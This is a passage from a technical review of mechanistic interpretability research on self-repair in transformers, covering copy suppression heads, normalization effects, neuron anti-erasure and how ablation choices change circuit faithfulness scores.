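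estimated effect = (replacement output − normal output) · gradient

This needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. But the gradient combines the component's direct effect with its indirect effect through later layers, and if the two nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the component appear to have no effect. For example, if the direct effect is 12.2 and the indirect effect is −11.2, the true total is 1, but overestimating the magnitude of the indirect effect by 9% gives a total of about zero.

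These numbers are plausible. Kramár and colleagues highlighted three components whose effects the shortcut had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. Among all components with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that contributes to the cancellation disrupts it, so the estimate detects the component again. This requires one extra backward pass per layer. The search then checks its top candidates with real ablations. GradDrop helps find components whose total effect the original estimate had underestimated, but a component whose total effect is small because later layers compensate for it will still look unimportant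 when ablated.

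## Copy suppression heads in GPT-2 small

Head 10.7 (also written L10H7) is an erasing component in GPT-2 small and one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Researchers know much more about it than about the erasing MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B. McGrath and colleagues did not work out what those layers respond to. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained most of what head 10.7 does on ordinary text and used the explanation to account for part of the self-repair that Wang and colleagues had found.

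Head 10.7 lowers the logit of any token that earlier components predict and that already appears in the prompt. In ordinary text that token is often wrong, which explains why training would produce such a head. On the IOI sentences that token is the right answer, so the head lowers the right answer's logit.

### Three steps

McDougall and colleagues call this behavior copy suppression. With the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war", it works as follows:

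1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7, working at the last position, attends back to the earlier "love" because the residual stream now predicts that word.
3. The head writes against "love", which lowers its logit and lets "war" come out on top.

The same steps occur in the IOI sentences, except that the copied word is correct. The name mover heads raise the logit for "Mary", then head 10.7 attends back to "Mary" and lowers that logit, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

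The team tested how typical this is on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit, and found all three steps in 80% of the sample. For instance, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the probability of a second "Adobe", which helps the model predict "passwords".

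### Evidence from the weights

An attention head uses one set of weights to determine where it attends and another to determine what it writes. Both can be studied without running a prompt. If the head attends to a single token, its effect on the logits is:

W · W_OV · E

E holds the embedding of every token after the first MLP layer has processed it, W_OV is the matrix that maps what the head reads to what it writes, and W is the unembedding. Their product is a matrix with about 50,000 rows and columns, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each column shows how attending to one token changes the logits of all tokens, and the diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit.

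For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. When the head attends to "love", for example, it lowers the prediction of "love" more than that of almost any other token. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which are rarely useful to copy. The head often lowers related words too, so an earlier "prisons" can lower the prediction of "prison".

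A similar grid, W · W_QK · E, describes where the head attends. Each row gives the attention scores when the residual stream predicts a given token. In 95.72% of rows, that token had the highest score.

The head responds mainly to what the model is about to output. McDougall and colleagues tested this because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so a head that detects earlier copies of the current token might also match predicted tokens. When they used a token's embedding in place of its prediction, the median rank of the matching token fell from first to between 64th and 79th.

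### How much of the head this explains

The team then designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. It keeps only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the token being attended to. It also replaces what the head reads from each earlier token with an average, unless that token is among the 5% that the model predicts most strongly at that point. The score is:

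effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(mean ablation)

D is the KL divergence from the normal output, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. By this score, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of predictions where mean ablation changed the output most.

The 76.9% figure depends on some lenient choices. When the team measured the absolute change in the model's prediction error instead, the score dropped to 45%. The ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, including ones that are not suppressors. The evidence is much stronger for what the head writes than for where it attends, because the ablation kept the head's real attention pattern without testing what produces it. When the researchers recalculated attention using only how strongly the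 model predicted each token, they preserved 25% of the effect. They raised this to 61% by including related words and fitting a separate adjustment for each token.

### Why removing a copier leads to self-repair

If a researcher ablates the component that copies a word, the residual stream predicts that word less strongly, so the suppressing head attends to it less and reduces its logit less. This is an example of anti-erasure with a known mechanism.

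To measure how much of the repair comes from each component, McDougall and colleagues compared its direct effect on the logit difference before and after the ablation:

share of component c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

Here x is the direct effect in the normal run, y is the direct effect after the ablation, and the sum covers all components downstream of the ablated heads. As an invented example, suppose head 10.7 goes from −2.0 to −1.2 while the downstream components together gain 2.0. The head's direct effect on the right answer is still negative, but its increase of 0.8 is 40% of the repair.

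In the real experiment, the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39% of the repair. The main text says all three name movers were ablated, but the plot's caption mentions only the two in layer 9, 9.6 and 9.9. The caption is probably right, because in the published version, *Copy Suppression* (2024), the plot labels the third name mover, 10.0, as one of the heads that responded to the ablation. The 39% should therefore not be taken as the negative heads' share of the repair in the original experiment by Wang and colleagues, who ablated all three name movers.

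Nearly all of this share seems to be copy suppression. When the team replaced only what the negative heads receive from the name movers, using activations from sentences with three different names, the negative heads almost stopped attending more to "Mary" than to "John". The average gap in attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The share is close to the roughly one third that Gupta and colleagues attributed to anti-erasure in GPT-2 XL, though they counted the sources differently.

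### Negative heads and backup heads

Most of the remaining repair came from other components, including the backup heads. Negative and backup heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways, but both responses help the right answer after an ablation:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| While the name movers copy "Mary" | Attend to "Mary" more | Attend to "Mary" less |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
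| After the name movers are ablated | Attend less, so suppress less | Attend more, so copy more |

This pattern is visible in the weights. For 141 names, McDougall and colleagues calculated how a name mover's output would affect the attention of each later head. They ranked the copied name among all 141, where rank 1 means the later head attends to it most. The median rank was 1 for both negative heads, and between 136 and 141 for the backup heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2. Head 10.0, the third name mover, had median ranks of 112 and 140 in response to the two layer 9 name movers, so it behaves somewhat like a backup to them.

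The weights thus give a fair idea of which heads will respond to the ablation and in which direction. The trigger for this response is less clear. The obvious candidate is the name's output direction, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". Backup heads might contribute less whenever the stream already contains a lot of that direction.

To test this, the researchers split the name movers' output into the part along that direction and everything else. They then edited the later heads' queries to keep only one part or the other. If the "Mary" direction were holding the backup heads back, removing it should have made them copy more, but it changed most backup heads' contributions very little.

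A second experiment added increasing amounts of head 9.9's output to the queries. Adding only the "Mary" part made the negative heads attend increasingly to the name, as expected, but did not produce the expected fall in attention from the backup heads. The signal that reduces the backup heads' attention is mainly in the rest of the name movers' output, and McDougall and colleagues could not say what it represents.

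This would fit Rushing and Nanda's suggestion that a name mover leaves a mark to show that the copying has been done, since such a mark need not point toward any particular name. But the experiments did not find one. The "Mary" direction also does not fully explain what negative heads respond to. The rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than that direction in making head 10.7 attend to the right name over the wrong one. The later work on counterweights is an attempt at a more general account of what such heads respond to.

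### Suppressors that repair one another

Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. Head 10.7 weakens the prediction of a token in the residual stream, which leaves head 11.10 in the next layer less to suppress. If a researcher ablates 10.7, the prediction reaches 11.10 at full strength and 11.10 lowers it more. Because 11.10 suppresses stronger predictions more, it takes over when another suppressor is missing and shows anti-erasure when a name mover is missing.

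McDougall and colleagues tested this by leaving head 10.7's direct effect in place while hiding its output from all later components. Head 11.10 should then suppress tokens that 10.7 has already suppressed, making predictions worse. The average prediction error rose by 0.0016, but by only 0.0008 when 11.10 still received 10.7's output, so about half of 10.7's indirect effect on the error ran through 11.10. Both increases are small compared with the 0.0102 from removing 10.7's direct effect. The KL divergence hardly differed between the two cases, which surprised the researchers.

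### Anti-induction and the same heads on other tasks

Olsson and colleagues had earlier noticed what are now called anti-induction heads. These heads do the opposite of induction heads, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and lowering the score of the token that followed it. Copy suppression offers a simple explanation in which an induction head predicts the repeated token and a suppressing head then lowers that token's score.

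McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both behaviors, using IOI sentences for one and repeated sequences of random tokens for the other. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. Random sequences contain no names or grammar, so a head like 10.7 cannot be using knowledge specific to the IOI task.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from prompts that state a falsehood, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian", and then repeat the sentence up to its last word. GPT-2 gave the true answer in 412 of 10,000 such prompts. Multiplying the attention of heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer by ten raised this to 5,274.

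When the prompt stated the truth instead, the same change made GPT-2 less accurate, and the true answer fell below 70%. This suggests that the heads don't recall facts or recognize falsehoods. Similar heads in the larger Pythia 6.9B had the same effect. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) likewise found that heads favoring the true answer work by lowering the false one.

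### Suppressors in other models

In the Pythia models, suppressors can help with the IOI task by lowering the wrong name. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found copy suppression heads that do this. They explain that the model already strongly predicts both names when these heads run, and the heads lower the one that appears more often. In Pythia 160M, the smallest model that learned the task, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists head 8.9 as lowering the wrong name and head 9.5 as lowering the right one.

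Removing a copy suppression head can have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, path patching either negative head raised the logit difference. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that in Pythia 160M, replacing the output of head 8.9 with an average lowered the logit difference by 2.66 from 3.79. To predict whether removing a head will help or hurt, we need to know both that it suppresses copies and which copied token the model predicts most strongly when the head runs.

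Dahiya and Blondin also traced how head 8.9 developed during training. After 2,000 steps, Pythia 160M preferred the wrong name and chose the right one in only 31.7% of cases. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but head 8.9 gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. By step 3,000, that share had risen to 85%. Putting the head's fully trained weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap in logit difference between the early and final models.

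One theory McDougall and colleagues proposed is that suppressors form to correct for crude copying learned early in training. Another is that they form to reduce overconfidence, since removing head 10.7's direct effect makes GPT-2 small underconfident overall. Copying did develop first here, which supports the first theory but doesn't rule out the second. Dahiya and Blondin say they do not know why copying develops first.

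Individual suppressors may matter less in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found them in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but their direct effects were much smaller, perhaps because larger models spread suppression over more heads. On the IOI sentences, these models had no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it, so the 39% figure has no obvious counterpart there.

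## Single heads on ordinary text in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama

Researchers first saw self-repair on narrow sets of prompts, either sentences about two people or short statements of fact. Rushing and Nanda later ablated attention heads one at a time on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, and found self-repair in all three. On average it made up for only part of what was lost, and it varied so much from token to token that the average is a poor guide to any single prediction.

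### One head at a time

Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and 1 million tokens of The Pile, the Pythia models' training text. At each token they calculated a head's direct effect on the logit of the token that came next. They then resample-ablated the head, replacing its output with the output it gave on unrelated text from The Pile, and recorded how much the logit changed. As in the Chinchilla experiments, they measured logits relative to the average over the vocabulary.

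For many heads in Pythia-1B, the average fall in the logit was smaller than the head's direct effect.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text mostly covers tokens where the head does little. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of each model showed self-repair, but the amount differed widely between heads, even within one layer.

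Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no other component should have been able to respond to the ablation. In Pythia models, a layer's heads and MLP read the residual stream at the same time, so only the final normalization comes after the last layer's heads.

### Variation between tokens

Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads (22.11 and 20.6) looked partly repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, in which case the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head.

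The other two heads (23.1 and 20.14) showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. This would be unsurprising in a head with small direct effects, but head 20.14 has large ones, so later changes probably cancel nearly all of its direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues found a similarly weak relation for whole layers in Chinchilla 7B. The scatter remained when Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads, although they had suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. They identified two mechanisms that each contribute to self-repair, but concluded that it is unlikely to have one clear mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that conclusion.

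### Repair by the final normalization

The final normalization divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length as a vector. If an ablation makes the stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows even if no head or neuron changes its output.

Let S be the divisor in the normal run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. Consider a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, so that nothing else can respond:

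1. In the normal run, the correct token's logit is the stream's total contribution to that token divided by S.
2. The ablation changes the total by S · ΔDE, where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the normal divisor.
3. The model now divides by S′, so the new logit is (S/S′) · (logit + ΔDE).

Subtracting the original logit gives the formula in Rushing and Nanda's paper:

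Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the boost to the model's original logit, and the second is the head's lost contribution, slightly enlarged. Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, which simplifies to (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE).

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10.5 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If the replacement output has no direct effect, the logit should fall to 10.0. The actual result depends on the ratio of the divisors:

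| S/S′ | Logit after ablation | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 10.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1.05 | 10.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.08 | 10.8 | +0.3 | 0.8 |

A 2% change in the divisor restores 40% of the logit lost to the ablation, because the divisor scales the whole logit and the head supplied only a small part of it. With a 5% change, the ablation seems to have no effect.

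S usually exceeds S′, and Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that this is because a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and the replacement, taken from unrelated text, is unlikely to point the same way. This shortening should be greatest when the head has a large direct effect, since other components are then probably predicting the same token.

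They checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, S/S′ was above one in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This order makes sense because zero ablation removes the head's output without replacing it.

Zero ablation can shrink the stream enough to reverse a head's apparent effect. For another last-layer head in Pythia-160M (labeled 11.10 in the text but 11.0 in the figure's caption), zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. Only the normalization could have caused this. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts.

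A higher logit also does not always mean a better prediction, because the smaller divisor enlarges the other tokens' logits too. In the example above, suppose the head contributes nothing to a competing token whose logit is 9.5. The correct token leads by 1.0 in the normal run. After an ablation with a ratio of 1.02, the logits are 10.2 and 9.69, a lead of 0.51. The normalization restores 0.2 to the correct token's logit but only 0.01 to its lead.

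### The 30% figure

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect. They counted results below 0% as 0% and results above 100% as 100%, because the values were otherwise too extreme to average.

Rushing and Nanda warn that the number is evidence that the mechanism exists, not a precise measurement. The limits make the average hard to interpret, because it would also be 30% if normalization repaired more than the full direct effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They say the figure may partly reflect something like this. Their paper also describes the figure inconsistently, sometimes as a share of the direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. If ablating a head removes 1.0 logit of direct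 effect and self-repair restores 0.5, with 0.3 of that due to normalization, then normalization restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for 60% of the self-repair.

In later measurements in other settings, normalization restored a smaller share of the removed direct effect. Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect in each of six Pythia models, using IOI sentences, and normalization restored between 1% and 15% of it. The difference is probably partly because they measured the lead of one name over another, which was between 4 and 5 logits in the intact models. A change in the normalization divisor adds less to a lead of that size than to a single large logit.

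Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked in three models. But they replaced a neuron's value with its value on an opposite statement, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. They accept that normalization matters when an ablation deletes a component's output, and say their bound does not apply to that case.

Normalization also does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each became. The probability that a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head was 0.941 in the ordinary model and 0.983 when they held every normalization divisor at its normal value. The changing divisors had increased the apparent importance of other heads, making the known backups harder to pick out.

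Whether normalization repair should count as repair depends on the definition of the direct effect. The usual calculation holds the normalization divisor fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared it with an exact version, which subtracts a head's output from the final stream and normalizes the result again. For the heads of GPT-2 small on text from The Pile, the two differed on average by 49% of the exact effect's size. Under the exact definition, the change in the divisor is part of the head's direct effect, so a head in the last layer of a Pythia model would show no self-repair.

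Baroni and colleagues also removed normalization from the GPT-2 models by replacing each divisor with a constant and training the models a little further. The models' prediction error on a filtered version of The Pile rose by only about 0.03 to 0.1. In these models S always equals S′, so any self-repair would have to come from heads and MLP layers.

### A few neurons that erase less

The other mechanism is anti-erasure by individual neurons. McGrath and colleagues had found anti-erasure in whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda examined the last MLP layer to see which neurons produce it.

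They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before that layer, and kept the 2% of tokens where the layer repaired the most. On each of these tokens, they picked out the neuron that repaired the most. It usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token in the normal run and a less negative one after the ablation, so it repaired by erasing less. The layer as a whole usually raised the correct token, so these neurons had the opposite effect to the rest of their layer.

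A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in its layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

This result needs careful interpretation, because picking the largest of 11,008 changes on each token will turn up a large one even if most changes are unrelated to repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of final-layer neurons change slightly, in both directions, and that many of these changes cancel. The changes in the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair. Llama-7B also fits the description less well than the smaller models. Its top repairing neuron typically had a negative direct effect, but the next ones did not.

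The neurons that do the repair also differ from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each token, and no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of tokens. They suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of related tokens. If so, predicting the repair on a new prompt would require knowing which neurons that prompt activates, not just which ones usually compensate for the head.

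Some erasure may not target any particular token. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found a simple reason why neighboring layers oppose each other in models whose MLP neurons have gates, as in Llama, Mistral and many other recent models. A gate is meant to pass a signal when open and block it when closed, but with the usual gate functions a closed gate passes a small negative multiple of the signal. Many neurons write in the same direction that they read, so when their gates are closed they subtract a little of whatever they read. Between 62% and 83% of the gates were closed at a given token. This explanation is simpler than the earlier suggestion by Patrawala and colleagues that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit.

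In all ten gated models studied, the next MLP opposed the previous layer's output no more strongly than that layer's output from a different token, so the opposition was not specific to what the previous layer had just written. Training a small Qwen model further while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function raised the average similarity between neighboring layers' outputs from −0.184 to +0.021. The average was −0.170 in a control model that kept the original function.

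If an MLP subtracts part of nearly everything it reads, ablating almost any earlier head will produce some anti-erasure, even if no neuron is dedicated to that head. This could happen alongside the stronger responses of a few neurons. But the measurements come mainly from the first two-thirds of each model and concern directions in the residual stream, so they do not show how much of the repair in a final logit arises this way. The MLPs in Pythia and GPT-2 have no gates, so their erasure must have another source.

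### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that training had selected for self-repair, but the normalization result made them doubt this. An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real input would produce, and some apparent repair may be an accidental result of that.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, under which self-repair would be expected even though training did not select for it. On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough estimate of the output, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads in different layers could then do the same job, and a later one would take over if a researcher ablated the first. Their idea that the name movers and the backup heads respond to the same signal is one case of this.

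As further evidence, Rushing and Nanda cite heads that react to their own output. They added a head's output to the residual stream it reads, then ran the head again. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, the direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. They call such heads self-repressing and suggest that the output may carry a signal that the head's task is complete. The hypothesis does not obviously explain other heads, which they call self-reinforcing, whose direct effect rose when they read their own output.

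*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports the effects of skipping single layers in Llama 3.1 70B as it worked through math problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model could change the prediction at the current token considerably, but it hardly affected predictions at later tokens. This suggests that the late layers mostly refine the current prediction and compute little that later steps use.

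Gupta and colleagues found a pattern in smaller models that looks like error correction. They measured the right name's lead over the wrong one after each layer. In the four Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the lead rose above its final value and then fell back to it. In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, the lead was highest at the output. But the pattern depends on the score used. When they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, the score peaked at the final layer in all six models.

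Rushing and Nanda also point to evidence against the hypothesis. The IOI circuit contains specialized S-inhibition heads, and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. Some jobs may be too basic or too demanding for a model to repeat in several layers, so the hypothesis could hold for name copying but not for other tasks. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, treats iterative inference and specialized circuits as compatible accounts.

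The same study cites self-repair as support for the iterative inference hypothesis. Self-repair supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because normalization and general erasure by MLP layers would both produce some self-repair even in a model that does not refine its guesses. A later head taking over is better evidence, because the hypothesis specifically predicts it.

### Ranking components and predicting sizes

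Rushing and Nanda respond to the worry that self-repair makes ablation unreliable by arguing that a circuit search only needs to rank components roughly correctly. They concede that repair can be complete on some narrow sets of prompts, and that the search may wrongly include or exclude borderline components if some are repaired more than others.

Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, from their own data, weakens the reply. It has large direct effects, but ablating it has no consistent effect on the logit, so a ranking by ablation could place it well below heads that contribute less.

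Ablation can rank heads correctly and still give very inaccurate estimates of how much each one contributes. For example, if three heads contribute 3.0, 0.5 and 0.05 logits, and later components restore 80%, 20% and none of those contributions, ablating each head alone would lower the logit by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.05. The top head would look 1.5 times as important as the second, although its contribution is six times as large.

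Gupta and colleagues' experiment on the six Pythia models gives real numbers for this problem. They chose the heads to ablate on one set of IOI sentences, aiming for a similar loss of direct effect in each model, and measured the result on 2,000 new sentences. All values are in logits:

| Model | Direct effect removed | Restored by suppressing heads | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLP layers | Restored by normalization | Remaining loss |
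|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models got slightly better at the task (a negative loss), and the three larger ones lost between 0.48 and 0.58 logits, rather than each model losing about 0.8. Knowing the mechanism in one model would not have helped much in predicting the result in the next. In the 410M model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression by the suppressing heads, while in the 1B model those heads contributed nothing and other heads more than made up for the whole loss.

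The change in direct effects after an ablation only partly shows how much a response matters. In the 12B model, the heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups restored only 0.07 logits in total. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their normal outputs, the loss from the ablation grew by about 0.30 logits. Either these heads supported the answer partly through their effects on later components, or losses in other heads offset their gains.

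Rushing and Nanda's data do support a more modest forecast of the average effect of ablating a particular head on ordinary text like The Pile, since much of the scatter averages out over a million tokens. But we have to ablate the head first to get that average, and we could not use it to predict the effect on the next prompt.

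## One circuit measured with different interventions

Even on a single prompt, a head's importance can have several correct measures, depending on exactly what a researcher changes and which later components can change in response.

### One head, four measurements

Suppose a name mover adds 1.0 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A later suppressor responds by subtracting 0.2, and a backup head adds nothing, so the three together contribute 0.8. If a researcher removes the name mover, the suppressor stops subtracting and the backup adds 0.6. (These numbers are invented, and the replacement for the name mover's output has no effect of its own.)

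The researcher can also freeze a later component, which means holding it at its output from the normal run. The measured importance of the name mover is the fall from 0.8:

| Intervention | Name mover | Suppressor | Backup | Logit difference | Measured importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | |
| Remove name mover, freeze both others | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Remove name mover, freeze backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
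| Remove name mover, freeze suppressor | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Remove name mover, freeze nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first result, 1.0, is the direct effect, meaning what the name mover itself supplied. The last, 0.2, is the total effect, which is the right number for someone who wants to delete the head and keep using the model. The 0.8 is what the head contributes after the usual suppression in a model with no backup. The 0.4 is the part of the direct effect that the backup alone does not replace.

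The drawback of freezing the suppressor is that it keeps subtracting a signal that is no longer there, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary run. With both later heads frozen, the model even prefers "John".

Another option is to leave the head in place and cut one of its paths. Cutting the path to the output lowers the logit difference by 1.0. Cutting the path to the suppressor raises it by 0.2, and cutting the path to the backup raises it by 0.6, because the backup now behaves as if the name mover had failed. The three path effects add up to the total effect: 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2.

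Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend path patching for cases like this. Replacing a head's whole output cannot show whether the head acts through a later component or acts directly while the later component boosts or cancels its signal.

In a real model, the parts rarely add up this exactly, because later components also respond to one another. Gupta and colleagues found this interaction when they froze responding heads in Pythia 12B.

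### Choosing the replacement

A replacement output usually has some effect of its own. Suppose the researcher replaces the name mover's output with its output from a prompt where the answer is "John". The head's contribution to the logit difference then goes from 1.0 to −1.0, a change of 2.0 before anything else responds. Half of that change comes from removing the head's support for "Mary" and half from adding support for "John".

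Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing also includes replacements that conflict with the rest of the residual stream and put the model in a state it never met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's output on every prompt with the one constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(model with the component fixed at a, normal model)

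L measures how far apart two outputs are, for example by KL divergence. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

They prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. The damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use replacements that don't depend on the prompt, so any extra damage they do must be spoofing.

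On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, most of the damage was of this kind:

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Counterfactual patching, the comparison in the last column, takes the output from the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods where it is possible, because it changes little besides the names. They object that someone has to design a matching sentence for every prompt, which is hard for ordinary text, and that the matching sentence can leak useful information about the original.

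Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between such matched prompts to zero or mean ablation in most situations, because it allows precise control. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the person, but not those that only predict that a country comes next. Zero ablation would disrupt both.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* cites an argument for resample ablation, which is that zeros and averages take a model too far from activations it can really have. But a resampled output can carry specific wrong information, which may be why resample ablation typically did more damage than mean ablation in the IOI test.

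Later components still self-repair under optimal ablation. Gradient descent finds the constant that works best given their responses, which could even be the one that best activates the backups. This suits Li and Janson's question of how well the model could do without the component. A researcher who wants the 1.0 from the invented example still has to freeze the later heads.

### How the IOI circuit's score moves

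The same choices affect the faithfulness scores of whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or full paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
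- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their IOI circuit. When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method, some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using resample instead of mean ablation tended to lower it, as did ablating at every token position. The published circuit is described as specific connections at specific positions, and the version closest to that description had a median score well over 100%.

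The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after taking the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.2 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.1/2.25, or 93%. Taking the percentages first gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%. On real prompts, taking the percentages first also gave substantially higher scores, and a few single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit's logit difference matches the model's on average but often differs from it on individual prompts.

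Miller and colleagues then studied a small transformer whose true algorithm is known, because a tool called Tracr compiled its weights from a short program. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so the connection looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three automated searches had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but each recovered the circuit that resample ablation implies perfectly once Miller and colleagues had all three ablate connections and scored them against that circuit.

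They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a circuit unless one also specifies the ablation. For IOI, they suggest using zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation to study only the choice between names.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation as a better standard. For circuits with 1,000 connections, it caused 32% less damage than counterfactual patching and 88% less than resample ablation. It also made the hand-built IOI circuit look close to the best possible for its size, since a search could reduce the damage by only 29%, compared with 84% or more under the other methods. Li and Janson count this in favor of optimal ablation because researchers built the circuit from careful study of the model. This argument is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had already found large errors in that circuit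 with their completeness tests.

### When the ablation supplies the answer

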